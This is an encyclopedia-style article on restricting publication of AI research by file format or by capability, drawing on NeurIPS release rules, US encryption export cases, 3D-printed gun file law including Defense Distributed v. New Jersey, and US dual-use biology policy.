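# Restricting the publication of AI research by capability or by file type

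## What AI researchers publish and who decides

Restricting the publication of AI research means withholding some of what a research project produces, or releasing it only in part, late, or to selected people. The usual reason is to prevent misuse, since a result that helps one reader defend a computer network may help another break into it. AI projects usually publish other material along with a paper, such as program code, trained models, datasets and test material, so anyone who wants to restrict publication has to say which of these the restriction covers. A rule can restrict types of file, such as executable code or model weights, or it can restrict anything that would let someone do a particular thing, whether it is a program or a page of prose.

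### The kinds of artifact

A research artifact is anything a research project produces that someone could publish. ACL Rolling Review, the shared peer-review system of the computational linguistics conferences, tells authors that the term may cover code, data, models "or other artifacts". *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how complete a model release is, lists 17 components, from the model's architecture to sample outputs. For publication rules, seven kinds of artifact cover most cases.

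| Artifact | What it is | What someone still needs to get a working system |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | An account of what the researchers did and found | Skill, and whatever the paper leaves out |
| Code | Instructions a computer can run: to train a model, to operate it, or to connect it to other programs | Weights, or the data and computing power to produce them |
| Model weights | The numbers a model learns in training | Code to run them, and a large enough computer |
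| Dataset | The examples a model learns from, or on which researchers test it | Training code, a recipe, computing power |
| Recipe | A human-readable account of how to produce a result: steps, settings, quantities, order | Data, computing power, and someone able to follow it |
| Schema | A specification of structure: data fields, labels, interfaces, tool definitions | Nearly everything else |
| Test | Anything that scores whether an output works: a test suite, benchmark, grader or reward function | A system that produces outputs to score |

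The right-hand column matters because the artifacts can partly substitute for one another. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), for example, released the weights of 16 models built on the Transformer, the standard design for language models. For 48 further training runs on a different design, it released the recipes and evaluation results but no weights. Anyone who wants those 48 models has to train them again, but because the recipes are public, the remaining obstacles are labour and computing time.

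That gap is the conversion cost, meaning the skill, time and money someone needs to turn an artifact into a working capability, and it varies widely. *Puro-2B* (2026) distinguishes developers who publish weights with enough code to run them, as with the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, from "open-recipe" projects that also publish the data (or a way to reconstruct it), the training code and the detailed settings. It also notes that a fully reproducible training run can still cost more than a small research group can afford. Its title, however, describes a small language model trained on a consumer graphics card for under 5,090 dollars. Publishing a recipe at that price is much closer to publishing the model itself than publishing a recipe that requires a data centre.

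Some projects publish nearly everything. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a 16-billion-parameter language model released with weights from every major stage of training, the settings, the data mixtures, the training code and the evaluation protocols. Other projects publish only some of their files. *It's All Training* (2026) comes with weights, a 5,000-row sample of its dataset and one piece of evaluation code, but not the training or data-generation code. The paper says it documents the method well enough for others to re-implement it. Nobody can confirm that claim without trying, but if it is right, withholding the code does little more than delay them.

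Schemas are the least familiar item in the table. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires one for every dataset that authors submit to its Evaluations and Datasets Track. This file, in a format named Croissant, describes the dataset and its structure in a form that software can read, but does not contain the data itself. Since this year the file must also record how the creators made the data, its limits and its intended use.

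How to sort artifacts into types is not fully settled. Developers commonly release weights under licences written for software, such as Apache 2.0. *The Model Openness Framework* argues that weights are data, and recommends releasing them under a data licence and keeping them in a separate file from the code that defines the architecture. This distinction is a technicality for licensing, but under a rule that forbids publishing code, it determines whether the weights, the most expensive artifact in the project, are banned.

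### Two kinds of rule

Four more terms recur in this debate. Research is dual-use if people can use it for both beneficial and seriously harmful ends, as they can with much of computer security and a fair amount of biology. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for the risk of releasing material that could "meaningfully increase misuse capability". Neither definition refers to a medium, so whether something is an information hazard doesn't depend on whether it is a sentence or a large program. Uplift is how much an artifact increases an actor's chance of success beyond what is possible with already available resources, so a paper that repeats a dangerous method from standard textbooks gives little uplift. Managed access means giving an artifact only to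 vetted people, under conditions.

A format-based rule restricts an artifact because of its file type, its medium or its readiness to run, and an official can apply it by looking at the file. A capability-based rule restricts an artifact because of what it enables someone to do, whatever its form. Applying it requires a judgment about who might use the artifact, for what, and how much it would add to what they already have. Rules often mix the two, for example by naming a file type and then adding a condition about danger, and it is worth checking in each case which part mainly determines what is restricted.

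### Who makes the decision

Authors make the first decision about what to publish. They can release everything, redact the sensitive parts, delay until a risk has shrunk, put the artifact under managed access, or release nothing. Navaie proposes a graded set of such options. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems and found that 27 released their source code or prompts and 27 withheld them. Of the papers that released something, 70% acknowledged dual use, compared with 44% of those that withheld. Among the papers that withheld, the reviewers found no concrete countermeasure besides the withholding itself. The sample is small, and a group may discuss risks at length without writing any of it down, but withholding code is still poor evidence that anybody assessed the danger.

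The laboratory or university that employs a paper's authors can overrule them on what to publish. *Physics of Language Models* notes that only the Transformer weights were cleared for release, which suggests that an internal review approved the recipes but not the other weights.

Conferences and journals decide next, but their power is limited. In its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) reserves the right to reject work that violates its Code of Ethics, and it can also revoke a paper's publication status and inform the authors' institutions. None of these penalties recalls a file that has already been released. The conference's paper template has a setting for preprints, which authors may circulate as they see fit, so reviewers may be judging work that is already public. The handbook also requires reviewers to keep any submitted code and data strictly confidential, which amounts to a small,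 temporary form of managed access, though NeurIPS does not present it as one.

Hosting platforms, the websites where researchers post code and weights, can take an item down or put it behind a request form. An open licence does not rule out such a gate. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for example, is an open model with published training data and code, licensed under Apache 2.0, but its developers still gate the repositories that hold the intermediate weights. Governments can attach legal penalties to a release, as they have done with encryption code and gun files.

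Because so many people are involved, it is often unclear who is answerable for a restriction. Navaie worries that exceptions for hazardous information could become a pretext for selective secrecy, and proposes leaving the decision to a committee made up of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one outside expert in the field. The members would sign a public log entry listing the categories of artifact they withheld and a date for reviewing the decision. No venue appears to have adopted this proposal.

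### The safeguards question at NeurIPS

NeurIPS requires a completed checklist with every submission and rejects papers without one before review. In Question 11 of the 2026 template, NeurIPS asks whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of "data or models that have a high risk for misuse", such as pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Authors answer the question as worded in the template. A copy of the conference's separate guidance page, printed in April 2026, has what appears to be an older version of the question that covers only models, although the notes beneath it mention scraped datasets.

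High risk for misuse is a condition about capability, but the question applies it only to models and data, and the examples it gives are also types of artifact. Agent code, a training recipe or a tool schema is neither a model nor, on an ordinary reading, data, so an author who releases only these can skip the question in good faith. *2-Step Agent* (2026), a study of how a decision maker learns from AI advice, answered "N/A" because it releases no new model or data, but under the official guidelines "N/A" is supposed to mean that the paper poses no such risks. Nothing suggests that this particular paper is dangerous, but the same justification would fit a paper that printed a hazardous method in full.

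*ScAn-Bench* (2026) is harder to classify. It offers a benchmark for predicting how language and vision-language models improve with scale, and reports that 100 language-model evaluations take 17 seconds with its predictor instead of about 3,500 hours on graphics processors. It answers "N/A" to question 11 without a justification. Elsewhere, it concedes that better predictions may contribute to more capable models, which people could misuse for surveillance or misleading content, but it attributes that risk to the models and not to the benchmark. It is probably right that such an indirect path does not amount to high risk, but the wording of the question did not call for that argument.

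Some NeurIPS rules apply regardless of file type. Question 10 covers harmful uses of any work, provided there is a direct path to them. Under its Code of Ethics, NeurIPS refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and tells authors who expose a security vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. However, the Code's rule on release is specific to a file type, since it calls for safeguards on "models" with a high risk for misuse or dual-use.

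The conference's reproducibility rules, by contrast, encourage disclosure. NeurIPS does not require code, and reviewers may not reject a paper merely for lacking it unless the code is central to the contribution. But a paper must give others some reasonable way to reproduce its results, such as detailed instructions. The 2026 handbook lists "descriptions of the code" alongside the code itself as a way to comply. An author who withholds a program for safety reasons can therefore comply by publishing instructions for recreating it. Giving registered users limited access is also acceptable, at least for closed models, but it takes more effort than adding instructions to an appendix.

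### An agent that repairs software

Suppose a research group has built an AI agent that finds and repairs flaws in software. A maintainer gives it a program, and the agent reads the source code, looks for mistakes that an attacker could exploit, writes a correction and checks that the program still works. The repairs are useful, but an attacker could also use the agent to find flaws and stop before it corrects them.

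The group could publish six things. The paper reports the method and the success rate. The agent code is the program that feeds source files to the model and carries out the model's requests. The weights are from a language model that the group trained further for this job. The training recipe describes which examples the group used, in what order and with what settings. The tool schema lists the operations the model can call, such as searching a file or running a program, and the inputs each one takes. The test suite contains programs with known flaws and scripts that check whether a correction removes the flaw without breaking anything else.

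A ban on executable files, read literally, would stop very little, because researchers mostly share AI code as source text that another program has to interpret. A more sensible reading, which bans code that is ready to run, would stop the agent code and the checking scripts in the test suite. It would still allow the paper, the recipe and the tool schema, which are documents, and the list of known flaws, which is data. *The Model Openness Framework* treats weights as data too. On that view, the ban would also allow the weights, and the group would need a second rule that names weights to withhold them.

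A stranger who collected all of this would have the trained model, a specification of the tools it expects and an account of how the group produced it, but not the program that connects the model to the tools. Maintainers who wanted to protect their own software would lack that program too, and outside researchers could not rerun the checks behind the claimed success rate. Whether the ban is worth having depends on how much work an attacker would need to do to write the missing program, and on how many defenders would give up without it. The group has to decide without knowing either.

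## Rules that go by format: encryption code and gun files

Governments restricted files by format long before anyone proposed doing so for AI research. In the 1990s the United States limited the export of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. More recently, federal and state authorities have restricted computer files that people can use to make guns. In both fields, officials, publishers and judges had to work out what a rule about "code" or "files" covered, and much of the difficulty arose because "format" has at least four meanings.

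### Four meanings of format

The medium is whatever carries the content, such as paper, a disk or a download. The file type is the convention for storing the content, usually shown by the ending of the file's name (.pdf, .txt, .stl). Content is machine-readable if a computer can process it without anyone retyping or scanning it. It is ready to run if a computer, or a machine it controls, can carry it out without further preparation.

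The same content can have some of these properties and lack others. Programmers write source code, which people can read, but in many programming languages a program called a compiler must translate it into object code before a computer can run it. Similarly, in manufacturing, computer-aided design (CAD) files describe the shape of an object, and computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) files direct the machine that makes it.

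| Item | Medium | File type | Machine-readable? | Ready to run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption source code in a book | Paper | None | Not until someone types or scans it | No |
| The same source code on a disk | Disk | Text | Yes | Not until someone compiles it |
| The compiled program | Disk or download | Object code | Yes | Yes |
| A design for a gun part | Disk or download | CAD | Yes | Usually not until software converts it |
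| Instructions for the machine that makes the part | Disk or download | CAM, such as G-code | Yes | Yes |

The agent code in the software-repair example would need its own row because it is source text that usually runs without a separate compiling step.

### The same code in a book and on a disk

In the early 1990s the United States treated encryption software as a munition, and the State Department decided who could export it. An exporter who was unsure whether the arms rules covered an item could ask the department for a ruling. Items the rules did not cover fell to the Commerce Department. According to EFF's *Legal Cases*, an online archive of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, State routinely refused export approval, while Commerce routinely granted it.

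In February 1994 Phil Karn, an American programmer, asked the US State Department whether its arms rules covered *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier whose fifth part prints source code for several encryption methods. Judge Richey (1996) recounts in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* that the department said the rules did not cover the book, but that this ruling did not extend to two disks available from the author. A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the source code from the fifth part. Karn (1994) pointed out in a letter that the disk contained nothing that was not already in the book, so the only question was whether it mattered that the code was on a magnetic disk instead of on paper.

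The department decided that the disk was a "defense article" and turned down two internal appeals. In its final letter to Karn, the State Department (1995) said that the arms rules exempted public-domain information only if it was "technical data", meaning know-how about making, operating or repairing a controlled item. Encryption software was itself a controlled item, not technical data, because it "can function to encrypt communications". Karn's lawyers had given officials a demonstration, but the department replied that a user could compile the disk's text files "with little effort". It added that leaving the source code uncontrolled would jeopardise national security, and that it was regulating the export of a working product, not the expression of an idea.

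Almost all of this reasoning is about what the disk enabled someone to do. If the department had applied the reasoning consistently, its rule would have been based on capability, and the book would have raised the same concern, since anyone who typed in the printed code could compile it just as easily. In practice, the outcome depended on whether the code was already machine-readable or had to be typed or scanned first.

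Karn sued, and Richey ruled against him in March 1996. Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items the government put on the munitions list, so Richey considered only the constitutional claims. One of them relied on the First Amendment's protection of speech, which Richey assumed, without deciding, extended to source code. He found that the government wanted to keep foreign intelligence targets from hiding their communications, and that this motive was unrelated to any ideas on the disk. A rule with such a motive must pass a moderately demanding test: it must be within the government's powers, further an important interest, and restrict speech no more than that interest requires. Richey held that the export rule passed.

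Karn also argued that it was irrational to treat a book and a disk with the same contents differently. But he had conceded that encrypting something took more time and effort with the printed code than with the disk. Richey found that difference sufficient, because this part of the Constitution required only a reasonable fit between a rule and its purpose.

Under the rule, a foreign reader who wanted the code as a file would have had to type or scan about 115 pages (456 to 570, according to Karn's *amended complaint*) and correct the mistakes. Only one person would have had to do this, since the resulting file could be copied for free. In a *Prepared Statement* to Congress, Karn cited Schneier's estimate that the first edition of the book sold 30,800 copies. The complaint also alleges that servers outside the United States already offered compiled versions of several of the algorithms.

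Richey declined to weigh facts like these because, he said, judgments about foreign policy belonged to the President. He did remark that foreign intelligence sources would have more encryption products to choose from without the restriction. That is probably true, though the additional products might not have made any difference to them. The case shows that a rule based on the medium could survive in court, but it doesn't show that the rule kept encryption from anybody.

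While Karn's appeal was pending, the government moved control of commercial encryption software from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and in 1997 the appeals court sent his case back to the trial court. In a suit by Daniel Bernstein, a professor who wanted to publish the code for his own encryption algorithm, Judge Patel held that Commerce's new encryption regulations were an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking). She objected in particular that the government treated encryption software differently from other software under the same regulations.

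### What counts as published today

The Commerce rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the government has since also tried to extend to model weights. Their broad exemption for published material, *§ 734.7 Published* in the Code of Federal Regulations, generally treats papers and programs alike. Software or technology (roughly, technical information) is exempt once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Public dissemination counts "in any form", including on an open website, as does sending a manuscript, an algorithm or a computer-readable dataset to a journal's editors with the intention that it will become public if they accept it.

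Encryption software is one of two exceptions. Software in the controlled class remains subject to the regulations even after publication, unless it is publicly available object code whose source code meets criteria in another section. A compiled program can therefore fall outside the regulations, even though the ability to run was the State Department's stated reason for controlling Karn's disk.

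The other exception is for gun files, in paragraph (c). Software or technology remains subject to the regulations, despite being public, if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It is for producing a firearm in one of four listed classes, or the frame or receiver of one (the part that houses the firing mechanism).
2. Someone makes it available "by posting on the internet".
3. It is "in an electronic format, such as AMF or G-code".
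4. It "is ready for insertion into" a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or other equipment that uses it to produce the item.

The paragraph combines both kinds of rule. The condition about firearms concerns what the file is for, and the others concern its medium, file type and readiness to run. The words "such as" mean that AMF and G-code are only examples, so saving a file in an unlisted format doesn't avoid the rule. Among files about making guns, readiness to run mostly determines which ones the government controls. An article describing how a receiver works may contain useful technical information, but a machine can't use it directly to produce a part.

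However, the regulation's two examples are not equally ready. G-code is a list of movements for a machine to carry out. AMF describes an object's shape and materials, and other software normally has to work out the movements before a printer can start. If "ready" meant that nothing remained to be done, AMF would be a doubtful example.

The exception also has a gap like the one in Karn's case. On a plain reading, it would not cover a printed book of G-code, which is neither in an electronic format nor on the internet.

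### Files that need conversion first

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers these regulations, addressed conversion in its *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021). The FAQs predate the current wording, which lists more classes of firearm, but the language about formats and readiness was already in place. One question is whether paragraph (c) covers CAD files as well as the CAM files that people usually feed to machines.

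BIS answers that the rule covers any file that meets the criteria, whatever its name. That includes a CAD file if software can turn it into an executable format "with no or minimal additional information or manipulation from the operator(s)". The State Department reasoned similarly in 1995, when it counted Karn's text files as working software because someone could compile them with little effort. In both cases, officials began by separating files that run from files that do not, noticed how easily people could convert one into the other, and extended the rule to files that are easy to convert.

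This makes the rule harder to evade, but an official can no longer always apply it just by looking at the file. Whether a conversion takes minimal manipulation depends on the available software and the user's skill. BIS does not define "minimal". It invites anyone who is unsure to submit the file for an official classification, which amounts to judging case by case how hard the file is to convert. As conversion software improves, more design files will come under the rule without any change in its text.

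BIS applies a "policy of denial", its most restrictive approach, to licence applications for posting controlled gun files, and no exceptions are available. Criminal penalties can reach 20 years in prison and one million dollars per violation. Reposting a file requires a licence even if it has been on the internet for years and many people have downloaded it. If someone posted half of a file and supplied the rest later, BIS would investigate that as evasion. Although paragraph (c) is limited to the internet, emailing a controlled gun file to a foreign national generally requires a licence under other provisions.

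BIS also considers a website that admits only Americans and Canadians. The publisher must have positive knowledge of who is downloading, so having visitors tick a box isn't enough. With proper verification, paragraph (c) would not apply to people downloading within the two countries. But BIS adds that limiting access may take the file outside the general exemption for published material and so leave it subject to the regulations.

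This could matter well beyond guns. The exemption is for material available without restrictions on passing it on, so a researcher who puts a controlled item under managed access may lose an exemption that posting it publicly would have secured. The effect is probably small for most authors, because most research does not need a licence under the EAR. Still, it gives a cautious researcher a legal reason to prefer unrestricted release.

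### Source code, object code and function

Patel's ruling started a longer argument about whether code is speech. Three federal appeals courts took up the question between 1999 and 2001, and Judge Krause (2026) reviewed their decisions in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, writing for the Third Circuit, the appeals court whose territory includes New Jersey. She distinguishes coverage from protection. Something is covered if the First Amendment applies to it at all, so that the government has to justify restricting it, and protected if that justification fails. A court can therefore hold that the First Amendment covers a program and still let the government restrict it.

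In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expressive. Krause stresses that the court relied on evidence. People write source code partly for human readers, and the record showed that cryptographers used it to state their ideas precisely and review each other's work. The court expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence that anyone used it expressively. One judge dissented, comparing encryption source code to a building tool. The court later withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the dispute had become moot.

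The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which another professor wanted to post encryption source code on his website. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and it did not require evidence about how they used this particular code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court accepted that code also has a function, but said judges should consider that afterwards, when they decide whether a particular restriction is justified. It sent the question of whether the encryption rules were justified back to the lower court.

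*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) was about software that unlocks the encryption on DVDs. The defendant had posted both its source code and object code, in breach of a copyright law against distributing such tools. The Second Circuit said that a programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech, though what a program communicates to its user sometimes is. Code that one programmer writes for another can also be speech, whether it is source code or object code, since a sufficiently skilled person can learn from either. But the court upheld the law because it applied to the code only for its capacity to make a computer decrypt a disc, which the court did not consider speech.

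The difference between source code and object code thus mattered a good deal in *Bernstein* but hardly at all in *Corley*. In both *Corley* and Karn's case, the government won by showing that it was concerned with what the software could do. This somewhat supports capability-based rules, at least where the concern is as specific as unlocking DVDs. Patel, by contrast, had objected that the encryption regulations targeted an entire field of applied research.

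### New Jersey's test of form and function

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing firearms and firearm parts, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018 New Jersey's Attorney General threatened legal action unless the company stopped publishing printable-gun files for use by the state's residents. The company took the files off its website and, from August to November, mailed the same files to customers on USB drives and SD cards.

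In November 2018 New Jersey's legislature responded with a criminal statute that covers distribution "by any means, including the Internet". The *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* on behalf of the company (Blackman and Flores, 2026) points out that the statute's definition of "distribute" includes displaying, sharing and advertising. The statute applies when the recipient is in New Jersey and is not registered or licensed there as a gun manufacturer. A separate clause makes it a crime for an unlicensed person to print the gun.

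Prosecutors have to establish that a file meets the statute's tests of both form and function. The file must consist of digital instructions, either as computer-aided design files or as other code or instructions "stored and displayed in electronic format as a digital model". It must also be something that a person may use to program a 3D printer to produce a firearm, receiver, magazine or component.

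The New Jersey statute is broader than the federal rule in several ways. It covers magazines and small components, while paragraph (c) covers only frames, receivers and complete guns. It also doesn't require a file to be ready for insertion into a machine, so it includes CAD files without needing an equivalent of the BIS answer on conversion. But naming a form can leave others out. G-code, which the federal rule mentions by name, lists movements and doesn't obviously count as "a digital model". Nobody has needed a ruling on that so far, but it would be strange if the statute covered the design and not the instructions that drive the printer.

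Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members want the files, argued that the statute was too vague to obey, though they conceded that it clearly covered some of their material. They objected to the words "may be used" because material that one programmer can use may be useless to another, so a publisher could not know in advance whether the statute applied. This is a serious objection to any capability-based rule, since uplift and the effort of conversion both vary with the person.

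Krause rejected the challenge, relying heavily on the test of form. She wrote that the law does not require perfect clarity, and that the statute begins with a narrow category that excludes the vast majority of code and file formats. Function matters only for files within that category. She also held that the challengers had misread the functional test, which does not depend on an individual programmer's abilities. Whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a factual question, regardless of what else the file can do. Some cases will be close, but criminal law already deals with close cases by requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

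So the condition about file format helped to save the condition about capability. Krause's first argument could not have defended a statute against distributing any information that someone may use to make a gun, because that statute would not have been limited by format. Her answer about function is less satisfying. A rough design that needs days of expert correction "may" be used to program a printer in one sense and not in another, and under the opinion, juries must decide how much correction is too much.

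### A ruling about a complaint

The free-speech claim was new to the Third Circuit. Krause held that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but that courts may not assume it does. Anyone seeking its protection must show that the code communicates ideas when used in the way the government is restricting. The First Amendment does not cover purely functional code that has no expressive purpose, use or intent.

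She rejected the comparison with a musical score because playing music is always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task without expressing anything. She also argued that code does not earn free-speech protection just because someone could learn from it. She used an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: robbing a bank would teach an onlooker how to rob a bank, but nobody has a free-speech right to do it. She thought aeronautical charts were a closer comparison, since courts have treated them as technical products even though they convey information. The same line of cases treats a guidebook to mushrooms as expression.

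In place of a general rule she listed five things for courts to consider:

- the technical nature of the code, for instance whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- what it is for
- what, if anything, it communicates

File format is relevant to the technical nature of the code, but it doesn't settle any of the other four factors. Two people could post the same file and get different answers if one posted it for study and the other only to run a machine.

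Krause did not apply this test to the gun files, because the complaint did not describe them well enough. The challengers listed plain text and PDF files alongside more technical formats with endings such as .stl, .stp, .igs, .sldprt and .skp. They explained that CAM files are ready for a 3D printer and CAD files are not, but never said which of the technical formats belonged to which group. Some items were described only as "files concerning" a pistol or a magazine, and might have contained only its history. Others were text files about gun laws, which the statute plainly does not restrict. As for expression, the challengers asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", which Krause regarded as a conclusion without facts to support it.

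The trial court had noticed the same problem and offered the challengers a chance to amend the complaint, with instructions about what to add, but they chose not to. The Third Circuit therefore affirmed the dismissal in February 2026 without examining the properties of CAD and CAM files. Krause said these files may not fit the division into source code and object code. The court did not hold that gun files are purely functional, or decide whether New Jersey's statute would survive if the First Amendment did cover them.

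People on both sides have overstated or understated the outcome. Everytown Law, the litigation arm of a gun-control group that supported New Jersey in the case, published *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). That title goes too far if it means that the court examined the files or weighed the state's justification. The Second Amendment Foundation complained in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) that the dismissal rested largely on technicalities and perceived gaps in the facts, which is closer to what happened. Cody Wilson, the founder of Defense Distributed, told Courthouse News that he rejected the court's description of the complaint and called the ruling an evasion of the question.

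Blackman and Flores make a better argument for the challengers. They say that the complaint compared the files to blueprints and alleged that none of them runs on its own, because making a gun also takes software, equipment, materials and human judgment. Under the Sixth Circuit's approach in *Junger*, those allegations would probably have been enough for First Amendment coverage, and the court would then have asked New Jersey to justify the statute. Krause considers function first, and publishers have to overcome it before the state has to justify anything. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a comment in a University of Richmond law journal, describes the decision as a new test and a new obstacle.

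A researcher who publishes code and wants a court in the Third Circuit to treat it as speech should be ready to show what it communicates and to whom. This would be hard to show for an unexplained executable but easier for a documented repository that accompanies a paper. Two weeks after the ruling, a federal trial court in Florida adopted the five considerations and denied a request for temporary relief, again because the pleadings lacked the facts to apply them.

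### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on April 10, 2026, and in August the challengers asked the Supreme Court to take it. The Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), petition 26-184, shows that New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. On September 24 the Court requested a response, which generally means that at least one justice wanted to hear the state's side before voting. New Jersey filed its brief in opposition on November 25. The docket lists no decision to grant or deny the petition.

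Even if the Court takes the case, it may not say much about gun files. One of the petition's two questions is about venue, because the appeals courts covering Texas and New Jersey disagree over where the case belongs. The other is whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code" without further signs of expressiveness. Blackman and Flores ask the justices to settle that threshold issue and leave the rest to the lower courts. If the petitioners won on that issue, New Jersey would have to justify its statute, and it might well succeed, as the government did in *Corley*.

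These limits apply only to governments. The First Amendment restricts Congress, and courts apply it to the states as well, but it does not oblige a private journal to print anything. A conference such as NeurIPS could refuse every submission that came with executable code, and a company could forbid its researchers to release any, without showing that the code was purely functional or that the ban was no broader than necessary. They would only have to persuade their authors and employees to accept the rule. A state university or government laboratory is part of the government, so a ban on publishing certain files there could raise some of the same questions as New Jersey's statute.

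## Rules that go by capability: dual-use biology and pathogen data

The encryption and gun-file rules started from a file, and officials then had to deal with what it could do, but US policy on dangerous biology started from the capability. Officials have asked what an experiment might produce and how people might misuse the result, however it is recorded, because someone could learn to make a virus more infectious from a paper, a lab notebook or a conference talk. They have rewritten the policy several times, most recently in July 2026, and a group of researchers now wants to apply similar reasoning to the data used to train AI models.

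### Outcome, threshold and actors

A complete capability-based rule names an outcome to prevent, how much help towards it is too much, and who might receive that help. The group with the software-repair agent, for example, could withhold any artifact that would let people with no security training break into other people's software in days instead of months. If the group were worried about intelligence agencies instead, the rule might not cover the same artifact, because those agencies already have good tools and would gain little from it.

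Few real rules state all of this, so whoever applies them has to fill in the rest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) proposes risk tiers for biological AI systems that combine a system's capability for misuse with its accessibility and the consequences of misuse, so the same capability can belong in different tiers depending on the other two factors. *From capability uplift to capability governance* adds that capabilities emerge when people combine data, models and other components. A dataset that was useless to an attacker may become useful once somebody releases a model that can learn from it, so nobody can determine what an artifact enables by examining it alone.

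### Proxies for capability

Because this judgment is difficult, officials often rely on a proxy, a feature that is easier to check and that they expect to accompany the capability. Three are common:

- **Topic.** A rule about all influenza research is simple to apply, but it covers vaccine trials along with attempts to make the virus spread faster.
- **Named agents.** A list of organisms tells a laboratory immediately whether it is affected. It misses organisms that nobody has listed, and it includes harmless work on those that somebody has.
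- **Training compute.** This is the number of calculations that went into training a model, which export law has used as a threshold for AI models. It measures the effort of training, whatever the model learned.

Models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in capability. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compared protein models matched in size and amount of training. The largest model was clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins when those proteins were left out of its training data, but a compute threshold would treat both versions identically.

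Proxies still have the advantage that researchers can find out whether the rules cover their work before they start. US biology policy long tried to keep that advantage by combining a list with a judgment about capability.

### Dual-use research of concern

In 2004 a National Research Council committee recommended reviewing certain "experiments of concern" in biology. The government adopted policies on dual use research of concern (DURC) in 2012 and 2014, and in 2017 it added guidance on pathogens that could cause pandemics. In May 2024 the U.S. Government combined and expanded them in its *Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*. Federally funded research fell into the policy's Category 1 if it met three conditions:

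1. It involved a listed agent. The list included the "select agents" that federal law already regulates, the pathogens in the highest risk group of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and most of those in the next group down.
2. Experts could reasonably anticipate one of nine effects, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or harder to detect.
3. The institution or the funding agency judged that people could misapply the resulting "knowledge, information, products, or technologies" to cause serious harm "with no, or only minor, modification".

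The third condition is the most purely capability-based. It treats information and physical products alike, and its threshold limits how much modification misuse can require, much like the "minimal" manipulation that BIS allows for gun files. It doesn't specify who might misapply the results, though, and a modification that is minor for a virologist may be impossible for almost everyone else.

Most laboratories didn't have to make this judgment, because a group working on an organism that wasn't on the list of agents could generally stop there. But the policy acknowledged that research outside the list could pose the same risks, and it could only encourage scientists to watch for such research.

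Category 2, which required additional review, relied less on named pathogens. It covered research expected to enhance, in specified ways, pathogens "likely capable of wide and uncontrollable spread" in humans and likely to cause at least moderate disease. It also covered reviving an extinct pathogen of this kind.

Both categories depended on the phrase "reasonably anticipated". An effect met this standard if people with relevant expertise would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excluded effects that were technically possible but highly unlikely. Two competent reviewers could easily disagree about which likelihoods are trivial.

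### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which halted federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* quotes the order's definition, which covers research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more transmissible or more able to cause disease. The report also notes that the order's list of covered activities resembles the earlier DURC effects.

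The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated July 20, 2026. It describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It drops the list of agents and applies to any biological agent, including any microorganism that can cause disease or other harm. It still uses a list of effects, which now has seven entries.

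Federal agencies may not fund research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of these effects if it could also have significant negative consequences for society. If the research could only "potentially" result in such an effect, an independent body must first confirm that it does not fall under the ban. The policy defines "have the potential" in almost the same words that the 2024 policy used to define "reasonably anticipated". It does not define "substantial risk", although that phrase helps determine whether the government bans research or sends it for review.

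The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create the agent. This exemption may be sensible, since a design can't cause infections until someone makes the agent, but it leaves the work most likely to produce AI models and code outside a mostly capability-based policy. The government has promised only an interagency group to monitor the field.

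The policy has few direct rules on publication. It suggests that journals consider stricter review for manuscripts that describe potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and it tells institutions to avoid releasing information that compromises national security. The societal consequences it covers "could include an information hazard", so a reviewer could in principle count what readers might learn from the results as part of the harm. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office, adds that the policy is not meant to stop researchers from publishing basic or applied work.

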